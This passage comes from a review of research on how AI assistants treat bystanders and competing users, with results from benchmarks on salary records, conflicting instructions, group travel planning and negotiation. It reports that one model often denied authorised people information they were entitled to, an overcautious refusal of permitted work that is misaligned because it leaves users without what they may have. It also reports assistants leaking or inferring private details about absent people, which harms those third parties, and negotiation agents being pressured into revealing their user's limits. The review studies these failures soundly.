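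The second test comes closest to measuring how a model treats bystanders, because the employees whose salaries are in the records take no part in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol protected them almost perfectly, but often failed to give authorised people what they were entitled to. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can protect absent people without being that unhelpful.

The test of conflicting instructions is much weaker evidence about fairness. The answer marked correct usually follows the more senior person's instructions, so a model can score 100% by always overruling the intern. Yang, Zhu and colleagues don't recommend such a hierarchy for real use, where they say authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent and people should be able to contest a decision. In the older man's flat, a hierarchy by seniority would rank the daughter above the care worker regardless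 of what either said.

In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), an assistant plans a trip for a group of simulated travellers, none of whom ranks above the others. They reveal their wishes only when the assistant asks, and some politely refuse to compromise on what matters most to them. Chen, Lu and colleagues report that the assistants missed some travellers' preferences, broke the group's constraints and produced plans that treated members unevenly. All the travellers could tell the assistant what they wanted, but the test did not include the hotel staff and neighbours who would have to put up with the group.

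Chen, Lu and colleagues describe assistants mishandling private information about absent people. Some assistants combined details from a user's emails, messages and calendar to draw sensitive conclusions about the user's friends or relatives. Studies based on contextual integrity, the theory that judges a flow of information by its setting, found that assistants disclosed things they shouldn't have and withheld things they could properly have shared. Models also leaked more in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one conversations.

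Researchers have proposed more remedies than they have tested. Of the 118 risks the review identified, 32 had a remedy that somebody had built or tried, 70 had only a proposed remedy, and 16 had none. Some of the tested remedies protect people who never use the assistant. For example, filters can remove bystanders' voices or images from a recording before the model processes it.

Others protect the user against everyone else. In one study of negotiation, an assistant failed if the other side pressured it into a concession or got it to reveal its user's limits, and the remedy was to make it more loyal to its user. Most people would want that loyalty from an assistant negotiating for them. But if the daughter's assistant were negotiating the care worker's hours, it would make it harder for the care worker to get Sunday off.
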